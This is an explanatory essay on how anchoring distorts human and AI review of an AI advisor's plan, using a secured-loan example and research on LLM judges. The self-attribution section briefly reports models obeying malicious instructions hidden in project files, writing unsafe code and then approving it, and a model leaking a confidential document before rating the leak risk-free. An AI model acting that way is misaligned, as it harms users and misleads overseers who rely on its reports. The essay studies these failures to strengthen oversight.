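A debt adviser who has seen clients lose their homes may make different mistakes from Ana's assistant. But if she first reads "£60,000 secured loan, 20 years, £465 a month", her own judgement may stay close to the assistant's answer. Psychologists call this influence of a first number, option or description on later judgements *anchoring*, and it persists even when people try to discount it.

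A finished plan anchors a reviewer in several ways. When the adviser reads Ana's plan, she learns that the goal is a lower monthly payment, takes £465 as the figure to beat, and compares this loan only with no loan. The plan also changes the adviser's task. If she read only the question "How can I lower my monthly costs?", she would have to think of answers. Given a completed application, she looks for mistakes in it. She may usefully correct the declared income and query a fee without ever asking whether Ana should borrow against her home.

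### The anchoring index

The *anchoring index* measures how far an anchor moves people's answers. Researchers give one group a low anchor and another group a high one, then compare the groups' average answers:

anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group of reviewers sees a plan costed at £40,000 and another sees the same plan costed at £80,000. If they estimate the true cost at £50,000 and £70,000, the anchoring index is 20,000 / 40,000, or 0.5. An index of 0 means the plan's figure made no difference to the estimates, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the figures did. The test needs two groups because a reviewer who agrees with a plan may think it is right.

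Professional judgement does not prevent anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison for the same crime. The judges who considered the higher demand passed sentences almost 8 months longer, a difference of about 36% of the gap between the two demands. A computer science student had played the prosecutor, so the demand was not based on legal expertise.

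*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large average effect, about 0.8 standard deviations, even after allowing for publication bias. The effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number or measures something different from the answer. *Anchoring in economics*, which pools 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, finds a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had suggested. The weak cases give little reassurance about reviewing a plan, because its figures are relevant and look like the result of careful work.

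Trying harder may not be enough to escape an anchor. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) suggests that an anchor makes people think more readily of certain features of what they are judging. An adviser who starts from £465 a month might think first of Ana's steady salary, which makes the loan look affordable. According to *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, paying people to be accurate often fails to move them further from an anchor, and people are typically unsure which way to adjust. But the meta-analysis finds smaller anchoring effects in studies with incentives or debiasing measures, so a warning may help a little.

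### What an anchored second opinion is worth

Larrick (2026) notes that accuracy improves most when going from one judgement to two. If judgements have independent and equally large errors, averaging two halves the variance, while adding a third removes only another sixth of the original variance. Anchoring reduces the gain from the second judgement.

In a simple model, the reviewer mixes her own estimate with the plan's figure, giving the plan a weight of k:

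review = (1 − k) × own estimate + k × plan's figure

The anchoring index is then k. If her own errors and the plan's are independent and equally large, the errors in her review have this correlation with the plan's:

k / √((1 − k)² + k²)

The correlation is 0.49 at the judges' index of 0.36. At an index of 0.5, it is 0.71, close to the 0.77 that Spiro measured between AI models' forecasts. A deployer who hires a human specialist because her errors differ from the advisor's could lose most of that difference by sending her the plan first.

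Anchoring can make her answer more accurate, because with k at 0.5 she in effect averages her estimate with the plan's. But it also shrinks her disagreement with the plan, which the executor relies on to catch bad plans. Suppose the executor holds any plan when the reviewer's cost estimate is at least £15,000 higher than the plan's. The plan's estimate is £40,000, and on her own she would have estimated £60,000, which would trigger a hold. After seeing the plan she estimates £50,000, and it goes through.

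### How well people judge an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people review plans in the usual order. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo planned six everyday tasks in a simulation, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. The 248 participants fell into four groups, by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could supervise the agent as it carried the plan out. For each plan, they said whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome.

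Among the 127 people who could not edit, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones. The consent ratio was 1.0, so their trust was no evidence that a plan was sound.

That figure depends on a strict definition of "flawed". One of the flawed plans, the credit card payment, still worked 78% of the time when the agent ran it unsupervised. The currency plan never worked without editing, because it put two transactions into one step and so the agent missed one. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

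Letting people edit the plan did not make their trust more accurate. Editing raised the currency task's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but made all three correct plans worse on average. In the alarm-setting task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the agent then ran alone. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Supervision helped more when people had something to compare the agent's choice with. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people supervised, though most of them still missed the mismatch.

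The experiment by He and colleagues used an old model, and participants stood to earn a bonus of only a few pence for each answer. It is strong evidence that looking over a plausible plan is a poor check, but no group worked out its own plan first, so the experiment doesn't test that alternative.

### Making reviewers question the plan

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think about a decision before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two on AI plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. In three of the five tasks, the plan contained a planted error that carried into the draft. The 214 participants read the plan and the draft. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.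 A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

In the raw results, people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who asked "what if" accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, so these results don't show that either question is better than none.

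A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts this. As published, it gives the assumptions group 55% lower odds of a correct verdict than the control group. Contrary to the raw results, it also reverses the order of all four groups and shows people as more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones. The statistical model may have predicted wrong verdicts instead of right ones, in which case looking for assumptions helped considerably. The paper does not resolve the conflict, so a deployer shouldn't rely on the technique without testing it.

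In interviews with 12 other people, the questions did prompt participants to return to source documents they had skimmed. One noticed that the plan seemed to assume information the task had not supplied. But another said looking for assumptions "helped me understand what the AI's motivation was", which is a step towards adopting the plan's framing of the problem. GPT-4o had also written the multiple-choice assumptions, although people could enter their own. For Ana's loan, a model might suggest "Ana's income will remain stable" and omit "Ana cares more about the monthly payment than about being out of debt".

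### Why expertise is not enough

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same AI agent on a data-science exercise. They had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, from data that didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent tended to invent a "leaver" label from some of the data and then predict that label from the same data, which made the resulting accuracy of 90% or more meaningless.

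Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this flaw in their work and didn't notice it. Four of those 11 were among the study's experts. Only two participants in the whole study recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experienced data scientists.

Experts scored 51% on average on questions about the work they had just produced, and novices scored 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. Across all participants, people who kept more of the decisions tended to understand the result better (a correlation of 0.73) but finish less of the task (−0.59). One of the two who understood the flaw said he worked through the data himself because "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

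In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed a finished analysis of a different question. The analysis openly excluded people who did not use the tool under study, and 70% of participants objected to this. Nobody noticed that it also reported a correlation near zero and then explained what a negative correlation would mean, a mismatch they could catch only by checking the words against the numbers. Ana's reviewer would similarly find it easier to question the 7% rate than to notice that cheaper insurance is missing from the plan.

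Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses because their sample was small and they did not randomly assign participants to do more of the work themselves. People who were already better at the task may have chosen to keep more control.

### How Ana could anchor her own reviewer

Even if the executor withholds the plan, Ana can reveal it in her first sentence. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people asking for a number include one of their own 20% to 50% of the time. The Program on Negotiation's *Seeking Advice from Others* gives the example of someone on a personal-finance forum who asked how large a deposit to pay on a car and whether $4,000 was enough.

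Reif and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 6,981 participants to find out why people offer their own figure when asking for advice. People who wanted to appear capable did so more often, and those who wanted to avoid influencing the advisor did so less often. Offering a figure made a good impression but reduced the benefit of averaging several opinions, because the advisors' answers then shared its errors. Gaskell's *How To Avoid Anchors And Get Truly Independent Advice* describes one of the experiments, in which participants estimated a building's height with help from six advisors. Those who included their own guess received answers that were too similar and ended up less accurate.

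*What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports two studies with 2,109 participants in which people who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to anchor their advisor. After half an hour with her assistant, Ana may well begin, "I'm thinking of a £60,000 loan over 20 years. Is that sensible?" The executor should therefore explain why it wants a fresh view and suggest that she say something like, "I have a plan, but I'd like to hear what you think first." This shows she has thought about the problem without revealing her answer.

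### Judge-first order

In *judge-first order*, the reviewer records a view of the problem before seeing the AI's plan. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Clean brief.** The executor prepares a *clean brief*, a case file with Ana's original request and the facts but not the advisor's argument. For now it also leaves out the lender's terms, which would reveal the plan. The file name and the form matter too, since "Secured loan review" or a box marked "loan amount" would give the answer away.
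2. **Written view.** The reviewer writes down what she thinks the problem is, which options she would consider, what she would recommend and what might change her mind. If numbers matter, she gives a range. The system locks this record before it releases anything else.
3. **Reveal.** She sees the exact terms of the plan first, and the advisor's reasons only after she has compared those terms with her own view.
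4. **Recorded change.** She keeps or revises her view and gives a reason. A new fact or an option she had overlooked is a good reason, but "the plan looks thorough" is not.

Under the lending-law procedure described earlier, the reviewer receives the lender's terms in her first bundle of documents and starts the meeting by asking the client what she thinks she is agreeing to. For an AI-originated plan, the reviewer should write down her first view before that meeting and receive the terms afterwards. If she needs more information from Ana, she can ask about Ana's income, debts and aims without discussing the loan.

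For Ana, the record might look like this:

| | Before seeing the plan | After seeing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | £1,245 a month is hard to afford, but the debts end in five years. | No change. |
| Options | Cheaper insurance, and longer terms from her existing lenders. | Adds a secured loan, because the 7% rate is lower than the 9% she pays now. |
| Longest repayment period | Eight to ten years. | Ten years. The plan gives no reason for 20. |
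| Home as security | Only if nothing else works. | No change. |
| Advice | Try insurance and the existing lenders first. | The same. If Ana still wants a secured loan, ask for ten years, at about £697 a month. |

Because of the first column, the reviewer has to explain why the loan should run for 20 years when she would have capped it at ten. She might otherwise have approved it after checking Ana's income and the fees.

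The record also shows how far the plan moves each reviewer. If a reviewer first writes ten years, sees a plan for 20 and settles on 15, she has moved halfway towards the plan. That is reasonable if the plan contained good information, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that more changes of mind do not necessarily mean better judgements. A deployer can plant bad plans among good ones and check whether reviewers move further towards the good ones. If they move equally far towards both, the plan is still anchoring them after the reveal, and the executor should give more weight to their first view.

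### Whether judging first improves the final answer

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the plan make one judgement that the plan can't have influenced, but their final answer might still be no better. *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) reports five studies comparing people who formed a judgement before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. In some of the experiments, participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*.

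People who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it than people who guessed before seeing it and then revised. This is consistent with anchoring, because anchoring experiments compare people who saw different numbers, while these studies compare two ways of using the same advice. People can move towards a number and still stop short of it. The result suggests that a reviewer who sees the plan first may also push away from sound parts of it, perhaps because she feels she should add something of her own.

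The people who judged first also ended up close to the advice more often, which is some evidence against the objection that judging first will make reviewers ignore good AI advice. Christina Rader, one of the psychologists behind these experiments, says that people often give their own opinions too much weight, and having written one down could have made them more stubborn. But the participants were making guesses with little at stake, and a professional who has signed a written view may be more reluctant to change it.

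For numerical questions, the deployer can reduce this risk by combining the two estimates itself. Suppose the AI's cost estimates are typically wrong by £5,000 and the reviewer's by £10,000, with independent errors. An equal average has a typical error of about £5,600, which is worse than using the AI alone. Giving the AI's estimate 80% of the weight reduces the error to about £4,500. To set these weights, the deployer needs a record of how accurate each has been, and the calculation works only if the reviewer's first estimate is independent of the AI's.

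Ana's central choice can't be settled this way, because there is no average between borrowing against her home and not borrowing. If the reviewer disagrees with the plan on that choice, the disagreement should be discussed with Ana, not decided by how accurate the AI's arithmetic is.

The cost of the extra time is more straightforward. At the £250 an hour assumed earlier, an extra half-hour would cost £125. With £37,000 at stake, that would be worth spending if it had about a one-in-300 chance of preventing the wrong loan. A careful reviewer would have to spend much of that half-hour reading the file anyway. Half an hour would be far too long for a calendar change, and reviewers would become less attentive if they had to write down a view on every small action.

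Some reviewers, however, have no useful view to write down. One novice in Ma and colleagues' study kept reading the agent's output while admitting that she could not "really pick out issues". Asking her for a solution first would have produced a guess, which could also have anchored her. A reviewer who can't name any options from a clean brief is probably the wrong reviewer, and it is better to find out before she approves the plan.

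A lay reviewer can still write down what she knows. Ana's sister may not know what interest rate is fair, but she may know that Ana hates owing money and might move house next year. The executor can ask her about those things first and leave the loan terms to someone qualified. Lay reviewers can also write down questions that any good plan should address, such as what happens if Ana loses her job, and then check whether this one does.

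### When to show the plan at once

Showing the plan immediately makes sense when the reviewer only has to check it against something fixed. Ana needs the form and the payslips to check whether the application states her income correctly, and an independent guess at the income would add nothing. The same applies to checking that the lender's final terms match the ones she approved.

Speed can also matter more than independence. If someone is emptying Ana's bank account and her assistant proposes freezing it, a reviewer should see the proposal straight away, because the freeze is easy to lift and every minute may cost money. The reviewer can write an independent view afterwards, before deciding whether to close the account for good.

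An expert can't write her own version of a long technical plan, such as a thousand-line program, just to review it. But before seeing the agent's plan, she can write down what it must do, which mistakes would be serious and how she would test for them, then judge the plan against those standards. If even that takes too long, asking her to name the plan's assumptions is a quicker fallback. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant increase in overall mental load from doing this, although its benefit is uncertain.

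When the stakes justify two reviewers, one can start from the clean brief and the other from the plan. The first can more easily notice that Ana may not need a loan, while the second checks the rate, the fees and the declared income. They should record their findings before talking to each other, or the second reviewer could anchor the first on the plan.

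## Keeping AI reviewers from adopting the plan's framing

Whoever runs an AI reviewer can start it fresh as often as needed and decide exactly what it reads each time. This control is its main advantage over a human reviewer, such as a debt adviser who has seen Ana's plan and can't forget it. Many systems lose this advantage by sending the reviewer the AI advisor's whole conversation. The reviewer may then accept the advisor's description of the plan as fact. If the same model wrote the plan, it may also judge it too leniently. If the reviewer answers several questions in one conversation, its first verdict may influence the rest.

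### Descriptions that pass for facts

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score from an earlier review affects a new one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition they saw only the task, the text and the grading rules. In another, they also saw a note that described the text as a revision and gave its previous score. The researchers picked this score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. The note was not meant to trick the models, and automated systems often leave such notes in a file.

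Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average grade fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average grade fell by 0.41 points.

Adding a note with an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's average grade for one creative text from 5.00 to 4.36, and the drop was nearly the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The anchoring index compares a low anchor with a high one, so it would be about zero despite the large drop. A deployer testing an AI reviewer therefore needs a third group of cases with no anchor.

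The leftover scores were all failing, whereas an advisor rates its own plan favorably. A second test is closer to Ana's case. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 items that an older model had misclassified in a company's system for checking message campaigns. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the older model's label, but only 11.3% when it did.

Telling the model to disregard the earlier verdict did not work reliably. The instruction prevented a loss of accuracy in a related test with wrong labels. On a summarising task, it did not reduce the shift in grades, and step-by-step analysis made the shift larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the information out.

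Who a reviewer thinks wrote a plan can also affect its verdict. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when they did not know the source, but all four gave lower agreement scores when the researchers attributed statements to Chinese people. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that models favour work labelled as an expert's over work labelled simply as human, and favour both over work of unknown origin. The models almost never mention the label when they explain their verdicts, so an executor could not rely on the reviewer's reasons to detect this bias.

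Newer models resist some of these cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Swapping the order, naming a famous model as the author or claiming that most people preferred the worse answer no longer changed enough verdicts to count as a bias. But rewriting an answer in an emotional tone still did, and so did adding an invented citation to the better answer. The rewriting may also have made answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

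The wider evidence on anchoring in language models is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models anchored less in price negotiations, and another in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports an anchoring test run in 2,430 versions, which varied the model, the instructions and how the anchor appeared, to show that such choices can change researchers' conclusions. A deployer should therefore test its own reviewer with the brief it will use.

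An AI reviewer can also trust technical language too much. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Scientists rated criticisms from these reviews, and AI "meta-reviewers" rated some of them too. Two experts agreed that 36 criticisms were wrong, but the meta-reviewer GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of them, mostly precise-sounding ones that other AI systems had written. It also dismissed 41 sound criticisms, typically because something in the paper answered part of the concern. In Ana's case, a line such as "other options considered" might similarly satisfy a reviewer, even though the assistant offered her only the loan.

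### When a model reviews its own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions such as code changes and emails. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the neutral version, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In another, it appeared in the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

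In the neutral version, the model rated a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in the model's previous reply, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing code.

Some effects were larger. In one test, models followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files and wrote unsafe code. They were then five times as likely to approve that code when it was presented as their own work as they were in the neutral version. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral version, but 0 right after it had leaked the document. Extra hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

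The models were able to find the faults in a new conversation. Being told who the author was doesn't explain the bias, because adding "you wrote this" to the neutral version typically changed average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and it mostly shrank or disappeared when the researchers put another model's code in the previous reply. Khullar and colleagues infer that a model somehow recognises its own answer, and suggest that producing an answer acts as a commitment. They don't establish the mechanism, and in a set of scam emails and similar situations the bias also appeared for actions the model had not generated.

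This bias is easy to miss in testing. When the models rated fixed examples they had not written, they separated good code from bad 99% of the time, even if the code appeared as their own earlier reply. A deployer who tests a reviewer on a stock set of bad loans could see the same result and then get a much weaker check in use. To catch the bias, the test has to let the model produce plans and then review them in the same format as the real system.

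The worst option for Ana is therefore to ask her assistant "How risky is this loan?" right after it has recommended the loan. Copying the terms into a new conversation avoids the problem, although a new session of the same model will still make many of the same errors. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect after half an hour of conversation is unknown.

### One verdict influencing the next

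Ana's plan raises questions such as whether she can afford the payments, what happens if she loses her job and whether she needs a loan at all. If the reviewer answers them in one conversation, its earlier answers are part of the input for each new one. After writing that £465 a month is affordable, it may be less likely to question whether she needs the loan.

Kim and colleagues observed this kind of carry-over in their study of scientific reviews, where the AI meta-reviewer's assessment of one criticism affected its assessment of later ones. They found it by reading the model's disagreements with experts, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies what the model reads first.

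When people mark essays, too, a good mark for one quality tends to raise the marks for others, which researchers call a *halo effect*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in AI and human markers on two sets of essays. On one set, the median halo effect for the AI markers was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The researchers ran this comparison after their planned one pointed the other way, so it is only modest evidence that AI reviewers are no worse than people.

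A second look in the same conversation doesn't seem to help. In the planted-error experiment described earlier, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) also compared four ways for one model to review its own work. Each method's score combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its reported errors that were real.

| What the reviewer saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new conversation | 28.6% |
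| The conversation that produced the work | 27.1% |
| The work and the instructions for it, in a new conversation | 23.8% |
| The same conversation again, with the first review visible | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new conversation clearly beat a second review in the old one, but did not clearly beat a single review there. An earlier version of the paper claimed that it did, based on a test of only the first of three runs. When Song averaged the runs and left out one whose records could not be verified, the advantage was no longer clear. So reviewing in a new conversation should make each verdict more independent, but may not find many more errors overall.

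The third row suggests that showing the reviewer the original instructions might even hurt, though the difference from the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Those instructions described how to write a tutorial or a program, and the planted errors were mostly visible without them. Ana's first message, by contrast, is the only evidence of what she wanted before the advisor replied.

### A standard from outside the plan

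Even in a new conversation, the reviewer needs something to judge the plan against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that an AI system reviewing AI-written code with no outside reference checks the code against itself, not against what people wanted. A model from another company is less likely to make the same mistakes, but it still cannot check for a requirement that nobody wrote down. Zietsman recommends starting with an *executable specification*, a set of examples with required results that a computer can check. AI reviewers would then handle only what these checks can't cover.

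Zietsman tested this by planting bugs in short programs. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, without a specification. Reviewers did worse when a program broke a professional rule that the code did not reveal. Four AI tools each reviewed a medical-coding program five times, and none ever noticed that it broke a rule about which codes may be the main diagnosis. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule in all five runs.

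The automatic checks caught every bug, but they targeted bugs whose location was already known, so an ordinary specification would catch fewer. The most useful result for an AI reviewer came by accident in one early run, when comments in the code stated the professional rules and the reviewer compared the code with them. So a written standard can help even when an AI system does the checking.

A standard can itself be wrong, as Zietsman acknowledges. Ana asked how to lower her monthly costs, and the loan does that very well. A reviewer that compared the plan only with her request could approve it. The deployer therefore also needs criteria for any large borrowing decision, written with debt specialists before a particular plan exists:

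- how the total repayment compares with the user's current debts
- whether the plan puts a home or other property at new risk
- what happens if the user's income falls
- whether there are cheaper or safer ways to meet the request
- whether the figures match the original documents

Ordinary software can check the first two without a language model. The timing matters because an advisor that had already settled on the loan could suggest "lowest monthly payment" as the test.

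### A clean brief for an AI reviewer

The full procedure could work like this:

1. **Fix the criteria and the questions.** The deployer stores both before the advisor proposes anything. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts on several of ten questions, so nobody should reword the questions to suit a plan.
2. **Start a fresh context.** The executor opens a new conversation and puts the case in the user's message, never in what looks like the model's own earlier reply.
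3. **Give the original request and the facts.** The request is Ana's first message in her own words. The facts come from her payslips, debt statements and the lender's documents.
4. **Add the plan without its justification.** The reviewer sees the terms, but not who proposed them, why, or what anyone else thought of them.
5. **Review one item at a time.** Each criterion gets its own conversation. To look for alternatives, the reviewer gets the request and the facts but not the plan.
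6. **Compare the results with the advisor's reasons.** The executor locks the verdicts, then shows them to the reviewer in another new conversation together with the advisor's reasons.

The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgements, so even with much longer documents, reviewing Ana's loan in separate conversations would cost far less than an hour with an adviser. But splitting the review can hide problems that involve two criteria, so the last conversation should also consider the whole plan. Splitting the review also doesn't correct for slanted wording. When Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return probabilities instead of text, asking about one criterion at a time left the models' average bias almost unchanged.

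### Ana's brief in two versions

An anchored brief for Ana's loan might read:

> Our lending specialist has found a way to cut Ana's payments by £780 a month. One loan at a lower rate will replace her car and card debts, at just £465 a month. She has a steady income, has considered her options and is keen to go ahead. A first check found the plan sound. Please look for any remaining problems in the application before we submit it.

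This version leaves out the 20-year term, the total repayment and the risk to Ana's home. It describes the author as a specialist, mentions an earlier approval and includes the claim that Ana has considered her options. It also sets the task as finding problems in the application, which presupposes that Ana should apply.

A clean brief for one of the criteria might read:

> Ana asked, "How can I lower my monthly costs?" She owes £60,000 on a car and several cards at 9%, with five years left. Her payments are about £1,245 a month and £75,000 in total, and none of the debt is secured on her home. The proposal is to repay these debts with a £60,000 loan at 7% over 20 years, secured on her home. Her payments would then be about £465 a month and £112,000 in total. The documents provided are her payslips, her debt statements and the lender's terms. If Ana lost her income for six months, what could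 she lose under her current debts and under the proposed loan? If the documents do not settle this, state what is missing.

The clean brief gives the monthly and total payments for both choices, so the reviewer doesn't see one figure without the other. Its question also doesn't suggest an answer, unlike "Is the loan safe for Ana?", which names "safe" as a possible answer. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, tests how much a model's answer shifts when the question names one of the possible answers.

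No brief is completely neutral. A reviewer can infer from the word "proposed" that somebody favours the loan, and the choice of facts depends on the criteria. But the deployer made that choice before the advisor had a plan to defend.

### What the reviewer misses without the conversation

Suppose Ana told her assistant that her existing lenders had already refused to give her longer to pay. A reviewer with only the clean brief may raise a false alarm by objecting that she should ask them first. It could also miss a real problem. If Ana had told the assistant that she must cut her costs by next month, the reviewer wouldn't know this and might approve a plan that takes three months to arrange.

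Anthropic's reviewer raised false alarms of this kind when it could not read users' messages. The AI reviewers in the *Nature* study could read the papers but often lacked a specialist's background knowledge. The experts' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer had missed what was normal in the field. For example, one AI reviewer wanted recordings from inside the brains of healthy people, and an expert pointed out that no ethics committee would allow this.

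A reviewer with less context doesn't always raise more false alarms. In Song's experiment, the reviewer in a new conversation reported about three false errors per piece of work, while the one in the old conversation reported about four. But the reviewer in the new conversation found fewer of the errors that depended on where people would use the work (13% compared with 18%), though Song did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The work in that experiment was largely self-contained, whereas many of the facts that matter for Ana's loan are about her life and aren't in the file.

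The last step of the procedure can correct many of these mistakes if it admits new facts but not arguments. "Her lenders refused on 3 June" is a fact the executor can check against a letter or Ana's own message. "The payments are comfortably affordable" is the advisor's opinion and shouldn't change a verdict. "Ana doesn't mind long-term debt" is harder to classify, because it may have become true only after the advisor talked to her. The executor should accept it as background only if she said it before the assistant suggested the loan, and otherwise leave the question for her to consider away from the assistant.

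Whether the remaining false alarms are worth it depends on the stakes. Suppose that, over 100 plans, a reviewer given a clean brief catches six more bad ones than a reviewer given an anchored brief, but also holds eight more good ones. If each hold costs £125 of somebody's time, the extra false alarms cost £1,000. Using the clean brief prevents £222,000 of losses if each bad plan would have cost its user £37,000, as Ana's loan might, but only £600 if each would have cost £100. In the second case, the user would be better off without the review.

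## How a second opinion changes the user and the first advisor

A reviewer who spots a bad plan helps Ana only if she acts on the objection, and she may also act on a mistaken objection and drop a good plan. The first advisor may take less care over a plan that somebody else will check. Researchers have measured the effects on both users and first advisors, but the latter only in human advisors.

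### Trading one mistake for another

*Over-reliance* on an AI system means following its advice when the advice is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its advice when the advice is right. Together they determine the consent ratio, which measures how strongly a user's yes indicates a good plan:

consent ratio = (1 − under-reliance) / over-reliance

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments on how a second opinion changes these two rates. Online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. For each review, they saw an AI model's answer, which was right on 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups always saw another worker's answer as well, which matched the AI's 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

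All three groups followed the AI less than the control group did, both when it was wrong and when it was right. With the peers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how good the AI's advice is. If a is the share of its advice that is right, the change in the user's accuracy, in percentage points, is

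12.0 × (1 − a) − 6.1 × a

The result is positive only if a is below about 66%. Suppose 900 of an assistant's 1,000 plans are good. At these rates, a second opinion on every plan would lead users to reject 12 more bad plans and 55 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Second opinions would mostly do harm for calendar changes, but with £37,000 at stake, as on Ana's loan, they would be worthwhile as long as each good plan rejected cost the user less than about £8,000.

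A debt specialist might cause less under-reliance than the peers in this experiment, who were often wrong. The published agreement rates imply that the three groups of peers were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. But participants couldn't tell when to ignore a peer. A peer's objection made people less likely to follow the AI even when the AI was right, and a peer's agreement did not make them more likely to follow it. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used disagreement as a rough sign of the AI's quality instead of working out who was right about each review.

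The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source matters. Some participants were told the second opinion came from another worker and others were told it came from another AI model, but all the answers came from people. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, over-reliance fell in three of them, and accuracy fell significantly in two. Since only the label changed, the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a real second model's mistakes.

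### When people have to ask

In the third experiment, 336 people either had no second opinion or could press a button to request one from a peer. Under-reliance still rose among those who had the button, and their over-reliance no longer fell significantly.

Only 31 people in the group whose peers mostly agreed with the AI and 44 in the group whose peers mostly disagreed, a little over a third of each, ever pressed the button. They pressed it slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers then matched these people with similar members of the control group. Among the 31, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies a consent ratio of about 1.7 instead of 1.3. The 44 also relied less on the AI's wrong answers, but they rejected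 more of its right ones.

This is the paper's most encouraging result, but it has the weakest evidence. The researchers did not plan the comparison in advance, it covers 31 people, and matching can't remove every difference between people who ask for help and those who don't.

### Later tests with newer AI systems

The film-review study appeared in April 2024, and its AI model gave a one-word answer with no supporting argument. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that such studies typically use models that predict a label, which a person either accepts or rejects. But Ana can accept the idea of a loan and reject the 20-year term, and a single rate of over-reliance would not capture that.

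*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested advisors more like current AI assistants. The 348 participants predicted people's incomes, reoffending and interest in a second date, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors and could revise their answers. Each advisor's predictions came from a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons. Small panels improved accuracy over a single advisor, but larger ones brought no further gain. When the advisors largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

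An executor should therefore not tell Ana that "three AI systems approve this plan". She would probably give that too much weight, and approval from three leading models can be worth little more than one independent opinion.

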